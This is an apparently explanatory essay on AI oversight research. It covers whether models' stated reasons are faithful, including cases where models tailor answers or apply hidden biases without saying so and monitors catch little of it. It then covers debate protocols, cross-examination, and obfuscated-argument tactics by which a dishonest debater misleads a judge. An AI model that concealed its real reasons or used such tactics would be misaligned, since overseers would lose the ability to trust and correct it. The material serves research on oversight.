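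Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often tailored their answers to user messages without saying so. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning didn't reliably help either. These results are discouraging for the hope that asking a model for its reasons will reveal the actual ones.

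Another model, acting as an outside monitor, scored the transcripts for signs of tailoring. It gave a tailored answer a higher score than an untailored one a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting the monitor read the chain of thought as well as the answer improved this by at most two percentage points.

Models may also mention an influence without saying that it affected their answer. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how models' own values shape their answers. In one test, Claude models sometimes mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning but didn't acknowledge that it had influenced the answer. In another, models mostly didn't mention any possible bias.

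### Influences that nobody planted

Planted cues are artificial, so *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that might affect ordinary decisions. Seven models decided on job, loan and university applications, and a program changed one attribute of an application at a time. The program flagged an attribute if changing it consistently pushed decisions in one direction and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

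In one example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped when the religious detail changed.

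Questioning the model about the rejection would probably not have revealed this, because lenders have good reason to consider an applicant's debts and anyone can check the ratio against the application. Only the comparison with the second application shows that something else changed the decision.

### Predicting the model's next answer

The tenant can run a similar comparison by editing a copy of the lease so that clause 14 requires two months' notice, then asking the question again in a new conversation. If the answer is still 30 September, clause 14 probably didn't determine it.

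Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a measure on this idea. They argue that anyone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Another model then predicts what the first will say about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

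(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has raised accuracy by 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the score is 25%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with scores between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues attribute this advantage to self-knowledge. The advantage is fairly good evidence that the explanations aren't merely rationalisations, since another model could have written a rationalisation just as well.

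But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle is respectable, but a judge who only debated its merits would not have learned that the model applied it inconsistently.

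An explanation can help someone predict a model's behavior well without describing how the model reached its answer. The engineer judges bridges by eye, but her load calculation would still help her client predict what she will think of other bridges. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran prediction tests with both people and models, and treats these tests as a measure of how useful an explanation is.

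Experimenters can also look for the cause without relying on the model's own account. In Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), *Would this change your answer?*, an investigating model finds odd behaviour in another model, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the two parameters *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently misled the model. Someone could have checked whether "2 to 9" was right by working through the arithmetic, without considering the names.

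Karvonen and colleagues consider many of the investigator's explanations partly wrong or incomplete, so they rely on the measured effects of the edits. They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. A predictor given these tools was no better at telling which edits would change the behaviour than one that saw only the transcript. For now, rerunning the model on altered inputs seems a better way to find out why it gave an answer than asking it or reading its internal activity.

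### Checking the claim instead

Zhang and colleagues agree that users can't rely on an explanation to show how a model reached its answer, but argue that users can still check the explanation's claims by testing their consequences or the steps of the arguments for them. Users decide whether to accept a claim from these checks, without seeing the model's internal state or reconstructing how it produced the answer. Zhang and colleagues call this verifiability without transparency.

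In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser notices that Lee is giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. This overlap makes the claim false, regardless of how the model wrote the schedule. Establishing that a claim is true takes more work, and they built a protocol to determine when enough checks have passed.

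Debate mostly relies on the same idea. In the prime-counting game, the judge tests one number for primality and doesn't need to know how Alice counted. Cross-examination looks more closely at what a debater meant, but it tests whether the debater's statements are consistent with each other, and an invented reason can pass that test.

The user gives up any knowledge of the model's motive. A schedule with no conflicts might still give all the best slots to speakers from one company. The organiser could check for that too, but only if she suspected it, because it isn't part of the claim she set out to test. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue more generally that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else a transcript conveys to the judge.

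For some decisions, people need to know the model's actual reason. Zhang and colleagues limit their theory to statements that are definitely true or false, and "this applicant should not get a loan" may not be one. The applicant can confirm every figure in the model's explanation and still not know whether the model would have approved her if she had belonged to a different religion. If she suspects discrimination, a good reason the model could have had doesn't answer her complaint, which is about its actual reason.

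A model's actual reason also affects how far users can trust it on the next question. Once the tenant has checked the notice period and the end date, she can rely on 30 September however the model arrived at it. But if the model only guessed that leases require three months' notice, it will probably be wrong about the next lease if that one requires two.

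## Cross-examining saved copies of a debater

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019 to find rules under which honest debaters reliably win. The debates were about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. A judge who knew less physics had ten minutes to read the debate, and the team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

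In the early debates, debaters could write whatever they liked. Judges often decided wrongly, even when they were smart and motivated and spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, then added a question of its own.

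The team then tried a stricter format in which each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one disputed objection. This narrows the debate to something small enough to judge. But each argument was limited to 250 characters, which is too short to explain an unfamiliar physical concept precisely, and dishonest debaters exploited the vagueness.

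### The ambiguity problem

Suppose a debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. X has two possible meanings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. The debater defends the first meaning if the opponent asks why X is true, and the second if the opponent asks why X implies Y. Since the next round covers only one of these questions, the debater can win it either way.

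This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, says they meant a more modest one. The judge can't rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

One of the debates was about whether a tub of water would overflow if air escaped from a large bubble inside an iceberg floating in it. It would not. Air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg weighs about the same as before and displaces the same amount of water. More of the ice is now below the waterline, but trapped air no longer takes up room there.

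Alice is the dishonest debater and Bob is the honest one. Alice argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but they don't displace more.

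Bob could tell the judge that Alice is using the phrase in two ways, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. They expect the problem to get much worse with concepts harder than displacement. Bob could also ask Alice what she means before deciding which claim to attack, but when many terms need explaining, the judge can't read all the answers. Asking her after he has attacked doesn't help, because by then she knows which meaning she needs.

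### Questioning a copy that cannot see what came next

Cross-examination takes this knowledge away from her. If the debaters are models, it works like this:

1. When Alice makes a statement, the system saves a copy of her as she is at that moment.
2. Later, Bob picks one of her earlier claims, objections or answers, and puts a question of up to 200 characters to the copy that dates from that statement.
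3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters. It knows nothing that happened after the statement, so it can't tell which part of the argument Bob wants to attack.
4. Bob can repeat the question a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to quote to the judge.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what Bob quotes. In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice, and he uses the answer to decide what to do next.

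If Alice's saved copies usually say that "the displacement" means only the ice's displacement, Bob accepts that it increases and attacks the conclusion. The tub overflows only if the total displacement increases, and Alice has claimed an increase only for the ice. If she now says she meant the air as well, Bob quotes her copy's answer.

If Alice's copies usually say that "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, Bob attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. Alice can't then say she meant only the ice, because Bob can quote her copy again.

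The copies may also refuse to answer, or reply that neither option is right. Bob then rephrases the question to address their complaint. If they still won't answer, he quotes them to show the judge that Alice is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues say only that they hope this will work.

Alice therefore has to choose between two bad options. If her copies answer consistently, Bob knows exactly what her argument means and can attack the part that is false. If they answer inconsistently, he can show the judge the contradiction.

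The same trick is possible in the prime-counting game. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but Alice claims there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, it does contain two primes, but she has counted 5 twice. If it starts above 5, the ranges don't overlap, but the second contains only 7. In Barnes and colleagues' example, the copy says that the range starts above 5, so the honest debater objects to the count of two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two counts don't add up to the total.

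Bob asserts nothing by asking a question. He hasn't said that the displacement stays the same or that any step is wrong, and he can ignore an answer that doesn't help him. The answer commits only Alice. Bob takes a position when he uses the answer to support an objection, which Alice can then dispute. He also can't stall the debate by asking "why?" forever, because each question and answer he quotes takes the place of an argument he could have made.

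Barnes and colleagues see two further uses for the method. A debater can make an opponent take a stance on a question the opponent would rather avoid. The debaters can also find out early which claims they agree on, and the judge can treat these as true. This second use depends on telling the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. Under the same instruction, a debater loses if the judge sees compelling evidence that the debater lied or misled, which is why a quoted contradiction is so damaging.

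Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they give no accuracy figures. In her 2021 interview on AXRP, Barnes said that saving copies was one of the things that made the team's debate rules feel much more promising.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination also lets a judge settle harder questions than ordinary debate does. With computationally unlimited debaters and a fast, reliable judge, ordinary debate can solve any problem in PSPACE but none outside it. A computer with enough memory to hold one transcript can find the winner by trying every possible line of play in turn, so ordinary debate can't solve a problem that needs more memory than that.

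Barnes and colleagues state that cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. NEXP contains PSPACE, and computer scientists expect it to be larger, though nobody has proved this.

To see where the extra power comes from, suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps. After each step, the computer's memory holds a long string of zeros and ones, called its state. Alice claims the wrong final state.

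If the judge can read a whole state, ordinary debate is enough, because the debaters can repeatedly halve the steps in dispute, as in the prime-counting game. Alice gives the state at the midpoint, and Bob says which half contains an error. After 100 rounds, one step is left, and the judge checks it.

If one state is longer than the entire transcript, Alice can only describe it roughly, and she can use the iceberg trick again. Her description of a midpoint may fit a huge number of exact states, some consistent with what came before the midpoint and others with what comes after it, but none with both. Whichever half Bob attacks, she can choose a state that makes that half correct.

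Bob can instead question copies of Alice saved at the start of the debate about one bit at a time, such as the 7,041st bit of memory at the midpoint. If the copies give one answer more than half the time for each bit, their majority answers determine an exact state for every step, even though nobody has written these states down. Bob can then choose the faulty half in each round as if Alice had published every state.

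Eventually they disagree about one incorrect step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If Alice states these bits as her early copies would have, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she instead changes a bit to make the step look right, Bob asks her early copies for that bit several times and very probably gets an answer that contradicts her.

The computation can also check an enormous proof. Alice claims to have the proof, and her copies answer questions about any part of it. The judge therefore benefits from a proof too long to fit in a transcript.

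This argument needs strong assumptions. The copies must not communicate or know anything about the later debate. Bob must also know how Alice's copies would answer. Otherwise, he would have to ask about an exponential number of bits to tell which half to attack. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making both debaters copies of the same model, so that each knows what the other knows. But in practice, one copy might spend its effort on its own case and know little about its opponent's. Finally, both debaters must be able to handle exponentially large objects.

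*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* says that an oversight method "accesses" a class of problems if a person with limited time has a strategy under which an optimal model would answer every problem in the class correctly. The person needs to know that the model is optimal but doesn't need to be able to verify its answers. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* compares several methods by the classes they access. Debate with cross-examination accesses NEXP, while several rivals access EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Most of these results are lower bounds, so a lower-ranked method may be more powerful than its result shows.

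A commenter under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* doubted that results of this kind bear on the safety of real systems, arguing that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so nobody can build the optimal players that the proofs describe. Another commenter replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as people trust a training algorithm more if it provably finds the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. The reply seems fair, but it makes the NEXP result a reason to try cross-examination and only a fairly weak reason to trust the verdict of any particular debate.

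### Checking one step of a written computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several problems with the earlier theory, including that real debaters have limited computing power and that human judgments are expensive. Their theorem on cross-examination covers smaller problems but requires much less of the debaters.

They define a debate with cross-examination as one in which both debaters and the judge can question independent copies of either debater, and the copies can't communicate. The judge can also look up selected parts of the transcript instead of reading all of it. Copies of a language model are easy to make. One can run several instances of the same model, or question a single instance after deleting the debate's earlier messages from its context.

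The theorem concerns a computation that takes *T* steps. Some steps may consult a black box, which stands for human judgment, by putting a question of length *l* to it. For now, the black box always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice claims that the computation outputs "yes", and Bob disputes this. The debate then has three moves:

1. Alice writes out a complete record of the computation.
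2. Bob names one location in the record where he says Alice made a mistake, and lists the earlier entries on which that location depends.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks whether the step follows from them. If it does, Alice wins, and if it doesn't, Bob wins.

Suppose Alice has checked a long contract for contradictions and recorded in entry 40,312 that clause 212 is consistent with the definition in clause 3. Bob names that entry. The judge reads the two clauses and decides, without looking at any other part of the contract or Alice's record.

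If the answer is "yes" and Alice gives the true record, every step is correct, so she wins whichever step Bob points to. If the answer is "no", a record that ends in "yes" must contain at least one step that doesn't follow from the entries it depends on, and Bob finds such a step by running the computation himself. The honest side therefore always wins, so *c* = 1 and *s* = 0 in the definitions of completeness and soundness.

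The costs are as follows, where O(…) means that the cost grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets:

| Party | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Runs the computation once and writes out the record | O(*T* log *T*) |
| Bob | Runs the computation once and finds an incorrect step | O(*T* log *T*) |
| Judge | Reads the entries for one step and checks it, with at most one question to the black box | O(*l* log *T*) |

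The factor log *T* is the number of bits needed to write down a location in the record. For a million steps, this is about 20. If that computation becomes a thousand times longer, the debaters have to do more than a thousand times as much work, but the judge's time grows by only half.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol without cross-examination, which uses repeated halving. The judge has to check about log *T* complete memory states, which takes O(*S* log *T*) time, where *T* is the number of steps in the computation and *S* is the amount of memory it uses. If each state has 100,000 bits and there are a million steps, the judge has to read roughly two million bits. With cross-examination, the judge's time doesn't depend on *S*.

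In this protocol, the judge looks up selected entries, as the second part of the definition allows, and nobody questions a copy. Alice writes her whole record before Bob says anything, so she can't adjust an entry to suit his objection. The record therefore serves the same purpose as a saved copy in the iceberg debate. Copies become necessary when the full record would be too long to write.

Bob has to do more here than in the iceberg debate, because he must say which step is wrong. He still doesn't have to give the correct entry or final answer. The judge checks the step, so Bob doesn't have to argue further.

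The theorem applies only if the debaters can write out all their reasoning in steps that people could judge, given enough time. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. It treats these judgments as fixed, although people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this problem with a separate protocol in which Bob can abort the computation at a disputed step.

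*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) extends the idea to the judge's work. Alice simulates the judge's computation step by step, Bob points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that. The paper proves that the judge then needs only O(log *n*) queries, where *n* is the length of the question, for any problem that a debate of reasonable length can decide. Making a question a thousand times longer therefore adds only a modest number of queries.

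### Substitutes for copying people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes for their experiments.

The first is backtracking. If Alice answers Bob's question in a way he didn't expect, the debate returns to the round that the question was about. Alice confirms how she will answer, and the debaters replay the debate from there, so Bob can change his moves in response. Once they get through a debate without backtracking, each must have predicted every answer they wanted to use. This has the same effect as if both had committed to their answers in advance.

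Backtracking depends on good faith, since a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back to an earlier round, in principle making it exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether the rules would work for models, which don't need backtracking. That seems reasonable, but their human debates therefore can't show how well cross-examination works against a player who abuses it.

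The second substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob each have a partner who leaves the room before the debate. Alice and Bob write notes explaining what they mean, and the judge doesn't see these notes. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning to suit the moment, he can challenge her answer. Alice's partner then reads the debate and notes only as far as the statement in question, and answers Bob's question for her. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins.

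Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version. A commenter on their post pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge even if it suspects nothing and would lose after a wrong guess. The challenge also lets Bob's partner see how the debate has gone, which could help the team later.

Another commenter called the incentive to guess blindly a fatal flaw and proposed a simpler rule. Bob asks a yes-or-no question, Alice and her partner answer separately, and Bob wins outright if their answers differ. Someone replied that Alice and her partner could agree to say "yes" to everything. Bob can counter this by wording the question so that "yes" helps his case. Alternatively, the organisers can randomly reverse the question for Alice or her partner, so that honest players would give opposite answers.

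### Objections

Cross-examination helps only if Bob can recognise the error once Alice has made her meaning clear. Barnes and colleagues think it may also give dishonest debaters new ways to force a draw. It doesn't solve the problem of arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to address that problem with a protocol that drops counterarguments. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists as an open problem how to bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without losing the new protocol's advantages.

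#### Non-committal answers

Alice's copies might avoid the dilemma by never saying anything definite. Asked whether some claim C is true, a copy could reply that the question is badly framed and that C is neither true nor false. This answer doesn't contradict anything or expose a flaw.

Barnes and colleagues reply that Alice needs definite claims to make her case. If her copy won't say that C is true, she can't use C in her argument, because Bob can quote the copy. They admit that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

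Their reply works well if Alice needs C. It works less well if the judge can't tell whether a refusal is evasive, because some questions are badly framed. In the iceberg debate, "displacement" might mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and it might include the air that the iceberg displaces above the water. An honest debater could therefore have good reason to reject both options in Bob's question. Letting the questioner rephrase helps, but a judge who doesn't know the subject still has to decide whether the complaint about the question was fair.

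#### Questions on which honest copies disagree

A dishonest debater can use cross-examination too. The commenter who proposed the yes-or-no rule saw that a questioner could ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest players might well answer differently, such as a more sophisticated version of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. If any difference between the answers loses the debate, the honest side would lose over something that didn't matter.

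In the discussion, another commenter preferred to have a person compare the answers. If one player says "dog" and the other says "canine", a person can decide whether the difference matters. The OpenAI team's main rules also have a person, the judge, read the quoted answers and decide whether they show that a debater lied or misled. This discretion protects honest debaters from trick questions, but it also lets dishonest ones try to explain away real contradictions as irrelevant.

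The rule that lets a questioner choose from about ten answers makes honest slips more dangerous. If an honest copy gives a stray answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one stray answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A dishonest questioner could quote only that answer. If the questioner had to report how all ten answers divided, the judge could distinguish one stray answer among ten from an even split.

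#### Whether the game has an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Barnes and colleagues suspect that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. Alice wants her copies to agree with each other, but she doesn't want Bob to predict what they will say. Since Bob is a copy of the same model, anything that helps her copies coordinate also helps him predict them.

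They illustrate this with two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies of each other, and teammates can't coordinate in secret. A team loses if its two members choose different moves. If a team reliably plays rock, the other team will predict it and play paper. If the players choose at random, teammates will often choose different moves and lose. Whatever the teams do, at least one has a reason to change.

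Barnes and colleagues offer no solution, but the later theory provides a partial one. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for written computations, the honest side always wins if it plays correctly, whatever the dishonest side does. Neither side can then do better by changing its strategy, so an equilibrium exists. An honest debater also has less need to be unpredictable, because copies that all report the truth agree without coordinating, and it does no harm if the opponent knows what they will say.

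Even if honesty is a winning strategy, training may not find it. Barnes and colleagues worry that judges who assume one debater is perfectly honest may reward complete honesty but not small improvements. Early in training, both debaters may lie, and neither would then learn much from lying a little less. A commenter thought they would still learn something, because the debater who lies more blatantly would usually get caught first. But the commenter added that this depends on how strictly judges punish lies about side issues, since a debater who is about to get caught will start arguing that the point is irrelevant.

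## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination can make Alice say exactly what she means, but Bob still has to find the error in what she says. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues used in 2019, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't point out a flaw in it. This spares the judge from weighing two long arguments against each other, and it works if Bob can find every flaw. Alice can exploit the rule with an argument so long that neither of them knows which step is wrong. Bob then loses even if he knows for certain that her conclusion is false.

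Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The argument has only a few wrong steps, any one of which makes it invalid, but it is too long for Bob to find one by checking steps at random. He can honestly say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

### The RSA-2048 example

In Barnes and Christiano's example, the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to recover from it. But quick tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors.

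Bob correctly answers that it does, citing the result of a primality test. He supports the test by claiming that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

Alice answers that it has none. She picks a number X such that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is about as likely to be below X as above it. She then makes two claims:

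1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but he can't make a located objection. If he could reliably say which one was false, he could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges until he had factored the number. For the same reason, he can't defend a rival claim about either step, such as "there is a prime factor below X". He can only offer an unlocated objection, that one of her claims must be wrong because his own argument is sound.

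Guessing doesn't help Bob much, because Alice can keep dividing the range. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), she splits it into many intervals and denies that any of them contains a factor. At most two of these denials are false, so with a million intervals, Bob has at most two chances in a million of picking a false one at random.

The judge could instead accept Bob's objection even though he can't locate the flaw. But Alice can make the same objection to his proof. She can say she doesn't know whether the lemma is false or fails to imply that the test works, but one of these must be true because her own argument is sound.

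If the debaters keep expanding either argument, they reach a small claim that one of them calls certain and the other calls very probably true. This claim is always true in Bob's argument and almost always true in Alice's, so a judge who checks it will usually see the same result in both cases.

If the judge ignores objections that don't locate a flaw, Alice's false argument wins, so the protocol isn't sound. If such objections are enough to defeat an argument, she can use them to defeat any long true argument, so the protocol isn't complete. The judge can tell the two cases apart by checking enough steps, but Barnes and Christiano point out that this makes the debate unnecessary, because the debaters could write out their whole arguments for a model trained to imitate a human checker.

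Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake is good evidence that his proof is sound, while his failure to find a factor is no evidence for her claims. The problem is serious when Bob can't give an explanation like this that the judge can follow.

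### How to build such an argument

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe, which Alice can follow without knowing where her argument goes wrong:

1. Start with the answer to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim would support the answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
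4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Defend each of these statements in the same way.

After many repetitions, Alice is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false claims to support almost anything.

An example from formal logic shows why the error becomes so hard to find. *P* ⇒ *Q* means "if *P*, then *Q*", and it is false only when *P* is true and *Q* is false. Alice wants to prove a false claim *F*, so she picks a claim *A* that has a 50% chance of being true and asserts both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If *A* is true, then *A* ⇒ *F* is false because *F* is false, and if *A* is false, her first assertion is false.

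She then picks two more claims, *B* and *C*, each with a 50% chance of being true. She defends *A* by asserting *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. She defends *A* ⇒ *F* in the same way, using *C*. Only one of the four new statements is false, and which one it is depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| Facts | The only false statement |
|---|---|
| *A* is false, *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is false, *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
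| *A* is true, *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* is true, *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

Each statement therefore has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Every further level doubles the number of statements but adds no errors, so after *d* levels a given statement has a 1 in 2ᵈ chance of being false. This is about one in a thousand after ten levels and one in a million after twenty.

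Cross-examination doesn't help, because Alice isn't relying on ambiguity. Her copies can consistently explain what every statement means, and Bob still won't know which statement is false.

#### Counting with estimates

In the prime-counting game, Bob could always say which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Barnes and colleagues consider a similar game in which he can't. Suppose both debaters can count exactly in small intervals but can only estimate most larger ones. They do know the true total for the whole range, and Alice claims a total that is too high by *k*.

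Alice estimates the count for each half and adds the estimates. The sum falls short of her claimed total by about *k*, so she raises each estimate by half the shortfall. Each is now too high by about *k*/2, which is too little for Bob to detect with his own estimates. He picks a half at random, and she repeats the process on that half.

Each round halves the expected error in the interval under dispute. If *k* is 8, the expected error falls to 1 after three rounds and to less than 1/100,000 after twenty. If the estimates are fairly accurate, Alice's count for the interval is probably correct by the time the interval is small enough to check, so her false total survives the debate even though Bob made no avoidable mistake.

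### Evidence from human debates

The problem came up when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She believed that without friction or other energy losses, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine.

For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which a fluid at a constant height has lower pressure where it flows faster. The principle seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so water from that pipe should squirt farther. But the principle holds only when no energy is lost, and she was sure that only energy losses could make the pipes differ. The argument therefore had to contain a mistake, but she couldn't find it when she played the honest side.

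A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing. But Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, because the judge would have to compare the overall strength of two arguments. They expected judges to do better with a single small claim, especially in fields the judges don't understand.

Barnes and Christiano later reported that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They found no easy way to locate the flaws other than looking at every claim. A judge also couldn't reject an argument just because it was long and depended on every step being right, since some honest arguments were too. One honest argument contained about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. To favour the honest side on the final claims, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which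 Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

The tactic also appeared in debates without a strict format. In one version, the honest debater explained an argument while the dishonest one questioned it, and then they swapped roles. The questioner doesn't have to defend a rival answer, but an honest questioner still has to find the weak step. It was less clear how much the tactic mattered in these debates, because a dishonest debater who can write freely has other options, such as changing the subject.

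This evidence is suggestive but thin. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* takes it as a sign that debates in some settings are likely to drift towards obfuscation. Barnes was more cautious, telling Filan (2021) in an AXRP interview that the team had not robustly shown the problem by experiment. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that people could get good at producing them with practice. A commenter who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

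### How much a debate can establish

The unlimited debaters in the PSPACE and NEXP results can factor RSA-2048 and find any false step, so obfuscated arguments don't work against them. Researchers knew real debaters would have limits, but they hoped models' internal representations would let them find errors in arguments far too long to write out. Barnes and Christiano came to think this hope was too optimistic.

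In their analysis, if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA (Merlin–Arthur). For these problems, a prover can write a polynomial-length proof that a fast, randomized verifier can check with little chance of error. This is much weaker than being able to settle a dispute about an exponentially long argument by examining a single path through it.

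*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows when debate stops being shorter than a full explanation. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain in terms a person can judge, so the full explanation has a million steps. In a debate, Alice would write out her 1,000 steps, Bob would pick one, and she would explain only that one, for a total of 2,000. But if neither of them knows which step is wrong, Bob has to examine the explanations of all 1,000, which again takes a million steps.

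A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that each debater start by writing out a detailed argument in language the judge can understand. The opponent could then quote any unsupported passage. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, though it is close to how debate would probably run in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for written computations has the same limit.

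Much of what a model knows may not break down into smaller claims that debaters can check. Barnes gave the example of a rule of thumb that a model learned because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule, one debater, Alice, could state how well it worked on each half of the training data and invite her opponent, Bob, to dispute either figure. But neither debater remembers how the rule performed on each example, so Bob may have good reason to distrust the rule and still be unable to say which figure is wrong.

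Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if checking randomly chosen steps would be likely to expose a flaw. This requires the argument to be short, or robust enough that a few wrong steps wouldn't make its conclusion false. They expected many important decisions to have no argument of either sort. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues prove guarantees for debates whose arguments are robust in roughly Barnes and Christiano's sense.

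### Letting the challenger state a doubt

The 2020 rules let debaters give probabilities, so Bob no longer has to call a step true or false. This required a new way to score debates, because debaters trained to win would learn to exaggerate if the more accurate answer won. If Bob honestly says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true and Alice says 99.99%, Alice would win whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time.

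Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Their rule takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave to the actual outcome. When the claim is true, Alice gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, on Bob. When it is false, she loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. Over 100 such claims, she gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6, so exaggerating lowers her total score.

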